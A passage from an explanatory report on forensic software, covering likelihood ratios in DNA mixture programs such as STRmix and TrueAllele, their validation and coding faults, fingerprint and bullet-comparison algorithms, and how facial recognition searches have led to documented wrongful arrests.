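(sum of weight × probability of each combination if the suspect contributed) ÷ (the same sum if he did not)

Because the simulation uses random numbers, two runs on the same data give slightly different answers.

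The program multiplies the ratios from all the loci, so even a little DNA can produce an enormous number. If 20 loci each gave 8.3, the product would be about 2.6 billion billion. In a firearms case described in the *Porter Memo* (2026), a swab of a gun yielded 520 picograms of DNA, roughly the amount in 80 human cells. The laboratory concluded that five people had contributed, and reported that the profile was more than 100 billion times more probable if Porter was one of them than if all five were unknown people unrelated to one another.

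The ratio compares Porter with an unknown, unrelated person. It would be much smaller if the alternative were his brother, who would share many of his alleles. The ratio also does not show how the DNA got onto the gun. Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for NIST, point out that a large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch can produce very similar ratios, although a jury might reasonably give them very different weight. A person can pick up someone else's DNA in a handshake and leave it on an object that the other person has never touched. Probabilistic genotyping therefore does not help establish whether the source of the DNA committed the crime, and more sensitive tests have made it harder to infer guilt from the presence of someone's DNA.

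### How far researchers can check the number

Researchers can test fingerprint or firearms examiners in black-box studies by counting their wrong answers. A likelihood ratio is harder to check because, as Butler and colleagues write, "there is no single, true likelihood ratio" for a sample. They explain that the value depends on the laboratory's methods, the program's model and the analyst's assumptions.

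Researchers can still test whether a program's ratios are exaggerated. A result with a ratio of 1,000 or more is, by definition, at least 1,000 times less probable if the suspect did not contribute than if he did. The probabilities of all such results if he did contribute add up to at most 1, so their probabilities if he did not add up to at most 1 in 1,000. People who did not contribute should therefore receive a ratio of 1,000 or more at most once in every 1,000 comparisons. If they receive such ratios more often, the program is overstating the evidence.

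This test works well for modest ratios, but it cannot confirm the much larger ones that juries often hear. The STRmix developer John Buckleton and his co-authors, quoted by Butler and colleagues, noted that checking a ratio of a billion would take over a billion comparisons with non-contributors, or a statistical shortcut. One of the largest public studies made 56,857 such comparisons in each of three laboratories, enough to test ratios in the thousands well. A ratio of 100 billion depends on the model being right far beyond the range that anyone has tested with such comparisons. It still has a much stronger basis than the one-in-10-million figure at Santae Tribble's trial, which had no model or data behind it.

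The likelihood ratio also does not account for laboratory mistakes, such as swapped or contaminated samples. The chance of such mistakes limits how strong the evidence from a reported inclusion can be, however large the ratio is.

Validation studies have covered a wide range of samples. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* describes a study in which 31 laboratories tested STRmix on 2,825 mixtures and found consistent performance across different chemical kits, instruments and proportions of DNA. The study in three laboratories used 265 profiles from one to six people. Another study diluted an even three-person mixture from 500 picograms to 4, which is less DNA than one cell contains. Across such studies, the ratio for a real contributor shrinks as that person's share of the DNA shrinks, as it should. In 2016 PCAST accepted this kind of software only for mixtures of up to three people in which the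 smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Laboratories have since used it well beyond those limits, and much of the evidence for doing so comes from the laboratories and the programs' developers.

NIST tried to assess that evidence independently, but announced with its draft review in June 2021 that there was not enough public data to do so. Several laboratories offered to show the reviewers their validation studies in private. The reviewers declined because other people would then have had to trust NIST's word instead of the laboratories'. NIST published the final version on December 19, 2024, after receiving 63 sets of public comments.

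The final review is more favorable to the software than publicity about the draft suggested. It calls probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for mixtures, provided that a laboratory has tested it on known samples as complex as the one in the case. But it repeats that there is too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliable laboratories' practices are. It also no longer attempts an overall assessment of reliability, partly because there is no true likelihood ratio to compare results with. It adds that most proficiency tests still use one person's DNA or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA. Because these tests are easy, a problem PCAST had also found in fingerprint work, a passing score is weak evidence of how well an analyst can interpret a mixture of five people's DNA from a gun.

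The accuracy of DNA mixture analysis also depends on the population. In *Decreased accuracy of forensic DNA mixture analysis for groups with lower genetic diversity*, Flores, Ho and colleagues (2024) simulated mixtures using allele frequencies from 83 groups of people around the world. People in groups with less genetic diversity share alleles more often, so someone who did not contribute to a mixture is more likely to fit it by chance. For six-person mixtures, the rate of false inclusions reached about 1 in 108 in one such group. For three-person mixtures, the highest rate was about 1 in 6,700. Using allele frequencies from the wrong population often raised the rates further.

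The simulation used a simpler method that ignores peak heights, so its rates are not those of STRmix or TrueAllele. It also assumed that the analyst knew everyone in the mixture except the suspect, which is easier than most casework, and the researchers expect real accuracy to be lower. Validation studies have varied the amount of DNA and the number of people much more thoroughly than the ancestry of the contributors.

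### When two programs disagree

Butler and colleagues collected 20 studies that ran two or more programs, or one program in several laboratories, on the same samples. The table gives results from four of these studies.

| Programs compared | Samples | Difference between the ratios |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix in three laboratories, same input files | 265 profiles, one to six people | Over 92% within a factor of 10 |
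| EuroForMix and STRmix | 129 mixtures, two to four people | 84% within a factor of 100, for real contributors without rare alleles |
| TrueAllele and STRmix | 48 mixtures, two to four people | 52% within a factor of 100; 26% apart by a factor of 10,000 or more |
| EuroForMix and MaSTR | 27 mixtures, two to four people | Up to a factor of nearly a trillion |

The two programs disagree most in the last row, but the disagreement matters least there. One gave a ratio of about 66 million billion and the other a ratio nearly a trillion times larger, and a jury would treat both the same way. A much smaller gap can decide a case when the ratios are low, for example when one program gives 10,000 and the other gives 10.

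The comparison of TrueAllele with STRmix covered 152 likelihood ratios. The researchers judged only 14 of the differences (9%) likely to change the conclusion, because most of the others involved ratios between one in 1,000 and 1,000, which they treated as uninformative. The 9% figure therefore does not apply to a laboratory that would tell a jury that a ratio of 500 supports the prosecution. The widest disagreement was over a four-person mixture in which the smallest contributor's DNA had degraded. STRmix gave a ratio above a million, favoring inclusion, while TrueAllele gave one below a millionth. The researchers traced much of the gap to how the two programs treat stutter and missing alleles.

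Cybergenetics reports a disagreement of this kind in a federal drug case, where TrueAllele gave a ratio of about a millionth for the defendant and STRmix gave about one tenth. Both results favored him, but TrueAllele's was strong evidence that his DNA was absent, while STRmix's was close to no evidence. The company argues that both programs were right and that STRmix used only about 10% of the data. That may explain the difference, but a defendant with access to only one program would not know that the two disagreed.

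The best-known dispute came from Potsdam, New York, where someone strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in October 2011. Police suspected Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother and briefly lived with them. The state police laboratory excluded him from every sample from the apartment that it could compare with his DNA, except a mixture from under the fingernails of the boy's left hand. It could neither include nor exclude him as a contributor to that mixture.

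The laboratory sent its data to Cybergenetics. The judge's order records TrueAllele's results as inconclusive, while Cybergenetics (2016) describes a mixture with 95% of the DNA from the victim and 5% from someone else, and no statistical connection to Hillary. Prosecutors charged him anyway, and in November 2015 a district attorney approached Buckleton, who ran the data through STRmix. According to Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016), STRmix gave inconsistent results, which suggested that Hillary's DNA might be present only when the user selected some of the data. Cybergenetics sells TrueAllele, which competes with STRmix, so its account needs some caution.

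Judge Felix Catena (Catena (2016), in *Decision & Order DNA Analysis Admissibility*) found STRmix generally accepted under the Frye test but, without choosing between the two programs, barred its results because the state police laboratory had never validated the program on its own data. STRmix needs six settings specific to each laboratory, and Buckleton had to assemble them from other sources, which he told the court was not best practice. He set the drop-in rate to zero, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary. Catena acquitted Hillary in September 2016 after a trial without the DNA evidence.

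In PCAST's terms, the program might have had foundational validity, but nobody had established its validity as applied. The district attorney had also told Buckleton by email that this was the murder of a 12-year-old, that the scrapings were the only physical evidence from the scene, and that the smaller contributor's alleles appeared consistent with the defendant. The judge did not find that the email had influenced him, and it could not have changed STRmix's arithmetic. But the person who chose the settings knew which answer the prosecution wanted, as the hair examiners had.

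Courts have since settled the general question in the software's favor. New York's highest court upheld the acceptance of TrueAllele's approach in *The People v. John Wakefield*, in an opinion by Chief Judge DiFiore (2022). In March 2025 a trial judge in the Superior Court of New Jersey refused to exclude STRmix results in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), in an order that named the two versions the laboratory had used. Courts could cite rulings like these to end the inquiry into software, as they cited the Bundy decision for bite marks. Catena's order is a better model because he accepted the program in general and then examined how it had been used on the sample in the case.

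### Errors in the code

In December 2014 government forensic scientists in Queensland, Australia, found that STRmix had given a wrong ratio. In March 2015 a newspaper reported that the fault had affected 60 criminal cases and that 24 of them needed new ratios. The developers replied in a statement on the company website (STRmix, 2016) that the fault appeared only in mixtures of three or four people, when the analyst assumed that one known person had contributed and several other conditions held. They said that the fault usually changed the ratio by about a factor of 10 and that they issued a correction within a week.

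Laboratories elsewhere then searched their old results. South Australia found 15 affected calculations among about 17,000, and all 15 errors had favored the prosecution. New Zealand found seven profiles worth reviewing among about 3,700. The largest change in South Australia's reissued results lowered a ratio from about 12.6 million to about 500,000. That change would hardly matter to a jury, but correcting the same 25-fold error would reduce a ratio of 100 to 4.

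STRmix (2021), a later response to critics, maintains that the Queensland laboratory amended all 24 statements before the cases came to court and that the changes were minor. The developers stand to benefit from that conclusion, though they published the figures for South Australia. They also deny a New Jersey appeal court's account that analysts found the errors after a court forced the company to reveal its code. They say that users and the development team found every fault by noticing odd results or by repeating the calculations another way.

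By May 2024, STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, a list kept by its developers, included fifteen faults that could affect a reported ratio. Most were small. One arose when the program's count of simulation steps passed 2,147,483,647, the largest number its counter could hold. The developers fixed this fault in one series of versions, then accidentally reintroduced it in later ones while making the code more efficient. A laboratory that had validated the corrected version would have had no reason to suspect the next one. In rare cases, the fault could produce a ratio that wrongly excluded someone who had contributed DNA.

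Still, the laboratories could rerun thousands of old calculations within a known set of conditions and find the few whose results had changed, which no one could do with a hair examiner's opinion.

The analyst's assumptions can also be wrong even when the program works correctly. Queensland's police reviewed cases from 2013 to 2018 after doubts arose about how many people had contributed to some mixtures, and identified 138 in which the result could have been important to the prosecution. Kenmore News' *Improvement to DNA analysis introduced* reported that the review had confirmed the integrity of every case, but gave no details that would let readers check this. Newer versions of STRmix can account for uncertainty between two consecutive numbers of contributors, such as three and four, so the analyst does not have to choose between them.

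### Lydell Grant

In December 2010 someone stabbed Aaron Scheerhoorn to death outside a nightclub in Houston. Six witnesses identified Lydell Grant in court, although one said only that he looked like the attacker. A police analyst testified that she could not exclude Grant as a contributor to the DNA under the victim's fingernails. In 2012 the jury convicted him, and he received a life sentence.

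Seven years later his new lawyers sent the original data to Cybergenetics. According to the Innocence Project of Texas' *Lydell Grant*, the company reported that the mixture came from Scheerhoorn and one unidentified person who was not Grant. TrueAllele also worked out the unknown person's likely alleles. The lawyers had these searched against the national DNA database, and they resembled the profile of Jermarico Carter, whom police had arrested near the scene a year before the killing. State tests confirmed the company's finding, and Carter confessed in December 2019. Grant had left prison on bond the month before, and his exoneration became final in May 2021.

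Software did not do this alone, since Grant's lawyers had already noticed that the 2012 data seemed to exclude him. A careful analyst might have cleared him at the time. But a human verdict of "cannot exclude" gives investigators nobody else to look for, whereas they can search a database for a separated profile. The confession then provided an independent check on the result, which is rare in casework. One witness later said he had picked Grant's photograph only because police told him others had already done so.

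Tiffany Roy, a DNA consultant, estimates that only about half of American laboratories use the most up-to-date tools (Dance, *Scientists are fixing flawed forensics that can lead to wrongful convictions*).

### Fingerprints

Computers have searched fingerprint databases since the 1980s, but they only list candidates for an examiner to compare. The vendors don't claim that these systems can identify the source of a smudged print from a crime scene. Calculating how strong a match is as evidence is a separate task, and few American laboratories attempt it.

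Xena, a program developed by researchers at the University of Lausanne in Switzerland, calculates a likelihood ratio for fingerprints. It simulates 700 ways in which pressure and movement could distort the suspect's clean print, then measures how well the crime-scene print fits them. It also compares the crime-scene print with a million prints from other people. The likelihood ratio compares the two results. When researchers later used Xena to compare the Madrid print with Brandon Mayfield's, it gave a very low score. That is encouraging, but it is one famous case, and the researchers already knew the answer.

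The US Army's crime laboratory built a simpler tool, FRStat. An examiner marks between five and 15 points on the two prints, and the program calculates how similar the patterns are, so the result still partly depends on the examiner's judgment. Army courts have admitted testimony about FRStat results from the laboratory's witnesses. Outside specialists later published a sustained technical criticism of the method.

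For *First impressions matter*, Cole and Sola (2025) interviewed 21 fingerprint and software specialists to learn why such tools have not spread. The reasons were mostly practical. Researchers need large sets of prints from known people, and governments rarely share theirs. NIST withdrew one small collection because the donors had not given proper consent, and one researcher has suggested using koala prints to avoid the problem. The companies that sell database searches could add a likelihood ratio, but their police customers don't ask for one. As long as courts accept an examiner's word, a laboratory has little reason to buy a program whose main effect may be to make its evidence sound weaker.

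Machine learning has drawn more public attention than either program. In January 2024 Gabe Guo, a student at Columbia University, and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that a neural network could often tell whether prints from two different fingers belonged to the same person. The network relied mainly on the direction of the ridges near the print's center and hardly at all on the small details that examiners compare. Fingerprint specialists replied that they had long known one person's fingers tend to have similar patterns, and that the result did not contradict the belief that every fingerprint is unique.

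The network was right about 77% of the time on a single pair. If it made both kinds of error equally often, a reported link would have a likelihood ratio of 0.77 ÷ 0.23, or about 3. Such a link could help detectives decide which of two burglaries to connect first, but it would be very weak evidence against a defendant.

### Bullets and bites

Software for comparing bullets measures the scratches that a firearms examiner compares by eye. A gun barrel has spiral grooves with raised strips between them, called lands, and small flaws in the lands scratch the passing bullet. A microscope scans each scratched area in three dimensions, and the program turns the scan into a profile of ridges and dips. It then slides one bullet's profile along another's to find where they match best. A barrel with six lands marks a bullet in six places, so comparing two bullets involves 36 pairs of areas. If the same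 gun fired both, six of those pairs should match, in the right order.

*Interactive Visualization Framework for Forensic Bullet Comparisons* (2025) describes a tool that lets an examiner inspect each of these stages, so that she does not have to take a final score on trust. Its data set has 3,120 scans, from 40 bullets fired through each of 13 barrels. As in Gaudette's hair study, the large numbers are misleading. The bullets form 124,800 pairs from different barrels, but there are only 78 pairs of barrels. Even if a program made no false matches on them, its true false positive rate could be nearly 4%, counting each pair of barrels once. Showing that a program can distinguish guns in general requires testing it on more guns, and another thousand bullets from the same 13 barrels would hardly help.

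Sliding profiles past each other also raises the risk of a false match, because each position is another chance of an accidental fit. Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024), in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, analyze this problem for cut wires, where an examiner must compare a short scratched surface with many stretches of a longer one. If each independent comparison had a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, 100 comparisons would produce at least one false match 9.5% of the time. Any reported error rate for a bullet program should therefore cover the whole search, including the choice of the best alignment.

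An algorithm need not be perfect to improve on current practice. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* analyzed a 2023 proficiency test in which none of the four questioned bullets came from the gun in question. On the three that were not obvious eliminations, examiners' false positive rate was 19.2%, far above the roughly 1% to 2% in the black-box studies, and 22% of examiners made at least one false match. One difficult set of bullets doesn't establish a general rate, but it suggests that an average can hide much higher error rates on hard comparisons. Examiners still normally compare bullets by eye under a comparison microscope. A program's score would help most if examiners had to record their own conclusions before seeing it, so that the two were reached independently.

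Bite marks are a much worse candidate for machine learning. A network learns from examples with known answers, but certified dentists could not agree whether many of the injuries in Freeman and Pretty's study were bites. A program trained on their opinions would reproduce their mistakes. Researchers could instead train it on bites made with known sets of teeth, but no program can recover detail that the teeth did not leave in the skin.

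## Facial recognition searches and wrongful arrests

Machine learning works much better on faces than on bite marks because developers can train a network on millions of photographs of people whose identities they know. The resulting programs are very accurate on good photographs, and police use them to identify people in security video. At least 3,750 state and local agencies in the United States were using them by 2025, according to *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025). Police have wrongly arrested at least 15 people after a facial recognition search pointed to them.

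### How a search works

Facial recognition software finds the face in an image, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network by adjusting it until it produces similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. Few of the numbers correspond to a recognizable feature, such as the width of a nose.

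Many programs compare two templates by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁ × b₁ + a₂ × b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a₁ and a₂ are numbers in one template, b₁ and b₂ are the matching numbers in the other, and a template's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If templates had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. Real templates have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

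A passport gate compares a traveler's face with one stored photograph and accepts the match if the similarity score passes a threshold. In a police search, the program compares the face from the crime scene, called the probe, with every photograph in a gallery, such as a state's mugshots or driver's licenses, and ranks them by score. Police can set a threshold or ask for the closest faces, however low their scores. In its tests, NIST (2019) calls a search without a threshold "investigation."

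An analyst then looks through the candidates and picks one or none. The search that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams in January 2020 covered a gallery of 49 million photographs, and an examiner chose the ninth of 243 candidates, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026).

### Ten strangers in ten million

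On images like those in government records, modern programs can miss under 1% of true matches while wrongly matching fewer than one in a million pairs of different people, according to Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. That false positive rate applies to a single comparison, and a search makes one comparison for every photograph in the gallery. At one false match per million comparisons, a gallery of 10 million people gives:

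expected false matches = 10,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 10

If the culprit is in the gallery and the program finds him, he is one of about 11 candidates. Without other evidence, each candidate then has roughly a 9% chance of being the right person. If the culprit is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, and the chance that the program returns no candidates is only about 1 in 22,000.

Police could raise the threshold until only one in a billion pairs of strangers passed it, which would cut the expected number of false matches to 0.01. But they would also miss more true matches, especially when the probe image is blurred.

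The wrong candidates also tend to resemble the culprit, because the program searches for people who look like him. Suppose a million of the 10 million people in the gallery share his sex, race and rough age, and that false matches occur once in 100,000 comparisons within that group and almost never outside it. The search again yields 10 wrong candidates, but now all 10 fit the witness's description. A detective who notes that a candidate is a white man in his fifties, as the witness described, has gained almost no further evidence that he is the culprit.

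Larger galleries also contain closer look-alikes. Argueta and colleagues searched for the stranger most similar to each of several men in police mugshots. The closest stranger's similarity averaged 0.18 in a gallery of 500 images, 0.25 in one of 5,000 and 0.41 in one of 24,000.

The FBI made this kind of mistake in 2004, when it wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield. The search could not have produced the right name unless Ouhnane Daoud, whom the Spanish police later identified as the source, also had prints on file with the FBI.

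### What the NIST tests measure

NIST regularly tests face-search programs on large sets of government photographs. The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August 2026 that its program ranked first in most scenarios of the latest round, including searches of mugshots against a gallery of 12 million people. It also reported that its errors in a test with visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gave rankings but no error rates. Accuracy had already reached 99.88% on 12 million mugshots in early 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

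These are excellent results for the task that NIST set. But NIST's miss rate covers only searches for people who are in the gallery, so it doesn't measure what happens when the culprit never had a mugshot. The probes were also mostly taken by officials who wanted a clear picture, while a security camera may catch a face from above, in bad light and across a parking lot. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) notes that even the best programs can perform much worse when the number of pixels between the eyes, a key measure of image quality, is low. NIST found in 2019 that for at least 5% of even the better images, the right person often came first but with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one.

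Programs have improved since then. Patrick Grother of NIST credits much of the progress to better handling of poor images, according to Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST*. The article also reports that NIST was preparing a study of the gap between the prototypes that companies submit for testing and the programs that police use. Until a department's own version has been studied this way, a top ranking is weak evidence of its error rate in casework.

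Cuellar and colleagues tested one open-source program on degraded images. They generated 50,000 artificial faces, drew galleries of 167 and repeated the searches 256 times with probes they had blurred, turned, shrunk, or made too bright or too dark. The program missed more true matches as the images got worse, especially with blur and low resolution, but false matches were most common when the images were close to their original quality. Both kinds of error were generally more common for Black women than for white men.

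The finding that false matches become rarer in bad images holds only because the researchers kept a fixed threshold. With a blurred probe, the right face may fall below the threshold, and the program returns nothing. Without a threshold, the program returns its closest faces anyway, so if it misses the culprit, everyone on the list is innocent. A gallery of 167 is also far too small to contain the look-alikes that a real search of 10 million faces turns up.

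Differences in false positive rates between demographic groups matter more in large searches. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) cites NIST's finding that these rates could differ by a factor of 10 or even 100. The top-ranked programs now show very small differences, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, but police don't always use one.

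### The person who checks the candidates

Departments rely on a human reviewer to reject the wrong candidates. Edakoth and colleagues tested how well this works by showing 801 untrained volunteers pairs of good passport-style photographs. Most of the pairs showed two different people whom one of four commercial programs had scored as very similar.

The volunteers wrongly accepted about 9% of the false matches that a program would make at looser thresholds, and 21% of those it would still make at a much stricter one. A stricter threshold reduces the number of false matches, but the remaining ones are the most convincing. The volunteers recognized only 67% of the pairs that did show the same person.

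At the stricter setting, a reviewer's "same person" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3 (0.67 ÷ 0.21). Trained examiners would probably do better. But the volunteers had clear photographs and did not know the program's decision, while a police analyst often has a blurred image and a ranked list of candidates. Argueta and colleagues cite an older experiment in which professional examiners, working from the eight closest passport photographs, were correct about 70% of the time. They also cite research showing that more accurate programs make the examiner's job harder, because the wrong faces on the list look more like the right one.

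### The documented arrests

As of April 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organization that represents several of those arrested, had listed 14 wrongful arrests. Yu and Wessler give the names in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. The list runs from Nijeer Parks in New Jersey in February 2019 to Beau Burgess in Florida in August 2025. It omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped his case after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Including him, the total is at least 15. The list also omits Francisco Arteaga, who spent four years in detention in New Jersey after what the AI Incident Database records as a misidentification.

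The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) notes that the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests involving facial recognition by January 2025. The known number has risen since then, partly because old cases have come to light. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, for example, was arrested in 2021 and spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited, but the ACLU did not take up her case publicly until 2026.

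Three of the arrests on the ACLU's list date from 2025. New York police arrested Trevis Williams that April after a facial recognition search with a blurry security-camera image, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they wanted. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in July, according to ZME Science's *NYC man was jailed for days because of a blurry CCTV image*.

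Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, was babysitting when officers arrested her in July 2025 for bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota. According to her complaint, as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), an investigator in a neighboring town ran a facial recognition search on the photograph in a fake ID the thief had used. Even a correct match would have shown only whose face was on the card. Lipps spent nearly six months in custody, partly while Tennessee resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. She went free on Christmas Eve after her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee.

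In March 2026, Fargo's police chief at the time acknowledged errors in the investigation (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). Lipps sued for $10 million in September, and by early December the city had asked a federal judge to dismiss the case (Electric 94.9, 2026, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit*).

Most of the people on the list are Black, though several of the recent cases involve white people. Almost everyone on it could prove they were wrongly arrested, usually with an alibi. Someone who had spent the evening at home alone, or who accepted a plea deal to get out of jail, would be unlikely to appear. The list therefore gives a minimum number of wrongful arrests, and since nobody knows how many searches police run nationwide, it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

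### Robert Dillon, from search to release

After a man tried to lure a young girl at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, police ran grainy surveillance photographs of him through FACES, a system that the Pinellas County sheriff operates for police across the state. FACES uses software from IDEMIA, which leads the NIST rankings, though not necessarily the version that NIST ranked. The search returned Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, with a similarity score of 93%.

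That figure measures only how similar two templates are on that program's own scale, and other programs use different scales. A detective could easily misread it as a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. The actual chance depended on how many other people in the gallery looked equally similar and whether the culprit was in the gallery.

Police put Dillon's photograph in a line-up, and a restaurant employee picked him and described him as a regular customer. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. License-plate scans did not show his car near the restaurant. Police used the facial recognition search and the employee's identification to get a warrant, and arrested him in August 2024. He paid for his release on bond and hired a lawyer. Prosecutors cleared him after he sent them text messages indicating that he had spent the day of the crime at work.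 By June 2026, Dillon had sued several agencies, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

The search had already selected Dillon for his resemblance to the man the employee remembered, so the employee's choice only appeared to be independent confirmation. The other people in a line-up, called fillers, usually resemble the suspect only in a general way. At least seven of the arrests on the ACLU's list followed a line-up of this kind.

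Argueta and colleagues tested the effect on 104 students. Each student studied a photograph of a man and sorted other pictures of him from pictures of strangers. After a minute's break, the student looked through a line-up of six photographs, one at a time. Some line-ups included the man, while in others the researchers replaced him with the closest look-alike from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images. The other five photographs stayed the same.

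| Photograph placed among the fillers | Line-ups | Times students picked it |
|---|---|---|
| The right man | 102 | 55% |
| Closest look-alike from 500 images | 208 | 8% |
| Closest look-alike from 5,000 images | 208 | 9% |
| Closest look-alike from 24,000 images | 104 | 20% |

Among students who picked someone from a line-up, those shown a look-alike from the largest gallery were also more confident than those shown one from a gallery of 5,000 images (6.2 against 5.4 out of 10).

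A witness's choice had a likelihood ratio of about 7 (55 ÷ 8) when the look-alike came from the smallest gallery, and less than 3 when it came from the largest. Police galleries are often a thousand times larger than the largest one tested. The experiment used only eight faces, all of Black men, and its participants were students who had studied photographs, not witnesses to a crime, so the exact figures should not be applied to real cases. But the ratio fell as the gallery grew, as the search arithmetic predicts.

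Combining the two experiments gives a rough idea of how weak the usual chain of evidence is. If a candidate has a 1 in 11 chance of being the culprit, the odds are 1 to 10. A reviewer's agreement multiplies those odds by about 3.2 and a witness's choice of the candidate by about 2.7, which raises them to about 0.87 to 1, a probability of 46%. This calculation assumes that the culprit is in the gallery and that the reviewer and the witness make independent mistakes. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, since the same resemblance misleads both.

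In Porcha Woodruff's case in Detroit, the search returned an old booking photograph of her. Police put an old driver's license photograph in the line-up, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim had not described the culprit as pregnant.

### "Investigative lead only"

Many departments tell officers to treat a search result only as an investigative lead, which is a reason to look into someone but never sufficient grounds for an arrest. This rule fits the probabilities, since a 9% chance that a candidate is the culprit is enough to justify a phone call but too low to justify an arrest.

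The policy also keeps judges from examining the software as scientific evidence. At trial, the prosecutor calls the witness who picked the photograph, and no expert testifies about the search. Rule 702 therefore does not apply, and nobody has to show the judge an error rate. The judge who issued the arrest warrant decided only whether there was probable cause, and heard only from the police. DNA software has had to go through admissibility hearings, such as the one in which Judge Catena excluded STRmix results from the Hillary trial, but a face search can lead to a prosecution without one.

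People can also stop describing a search result as a "lead" as they pass it along. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator emailed an image of the thief to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and sent back Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that facial recognition had identified her, but did not say who ran the search. The investigator then wrote to police in the other two counties, saying only that she had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's case. The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the women looked similar, but did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland.

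Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger in 2023 after a match from a casino's facial recognition system rather than a police search. The Innocence Project and the ACLU took up his case in September 2026 (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). The city's liability may depend on how it trained its officers (Burt, 2026, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*).

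The police department in Florence, Kentucky, had a policy of treating facial recognition matches only as leads when Detective Ryan Kilmer sought Osorio's arrest. In November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also saw good reason to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the case has not reached trial. If other courts agree with Meredith, police will face a constitutional limit as well as internal policy, although a lawsuit can enforce that limit only after an arrest.

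Some places have made the rule stricter. Under the 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face-search lead and a photo line-up. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars the line-up itself unless police have other evidence against the person. This also protects the witness's memory, because a witness who has seen a look-alike's photograph may go on remembering that face. But the law would not have helped Kimberlee Williams, because the detectives in her case relied on their own comparison of the photographs. A rule that applied to every warrant, with or without a line-up, would cover cases like hers. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition altogether.

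### The case for the searches

Police and vendors can reasonably say that a detective with a clear picture of a robber but no name has few better options than facial recognition. He can publish the picture and wait for tips, but the people who send them can also mistake one face for another. Between 2020 and 2024, the Miami police ran 2,500 facial recognition searches that led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, according to the AI Incident Database's summary of a Washington Post investigation. The US government's *Biometric Technology Report*, published by DHS, DOJ and OSTP in December 2024, calls biometrics "an important, and often critical, tool" for law enforcement.

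A facial recognition search can in principle also clear people. If police have arrested the wrong man, a good match to someone else gives them another person to investigate, as a DNA database search did in the Lydell Grant case.

Supporters also blame the wrongful arrests on the officers. Dillon's text messages, Lipps's bank records and Trevis Williams's height were available before the arrests. Jacksonville police treated candidates as probable cause when they should have investigated them as leads, according to McConvey (2026) in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. Officer error is the best argument against a ban, because checking an alibi takes far less effort than improving an algorithm. It is a weaker argument for keeping the current rules, since officers in different states have skipped the same checks since 2019.

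Cuellar and colleagues argue that facial recognition outperforms older forensic methods, citing a false positive rate of 0.0001%, compared with about 0.1% for fingerprints and 1% for firearms. This comparison favors facial recognition because its rate is for single comparisons of good photographs, whereas the fingerprint rate comes from pairs that researchers chose to be difficult. A comparable rate for faces would have to come from the look-alikes at the top of a large search, where Edakoth's volunteers were wrong 21% of the time.

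The Miami numbers are inconclusive too, because they don't show how many of the 186 arrests were mistaken or how many of the 50 convictions would have happened without the software.

### Which old failures recur

Facial recognition has a much better scientific basis than bite marks or hair comparison ever had, because NIST has measured false positive rates on millions of images. But researchers have barely tested the whole sequence of steps that police use, from a poor image to a witness's choice. Argueta and colleagues describe their experiment as the first on how gallery size affects line-ups. It appeared in 2026, seven years after the earliest arrest on the ACLU's list.

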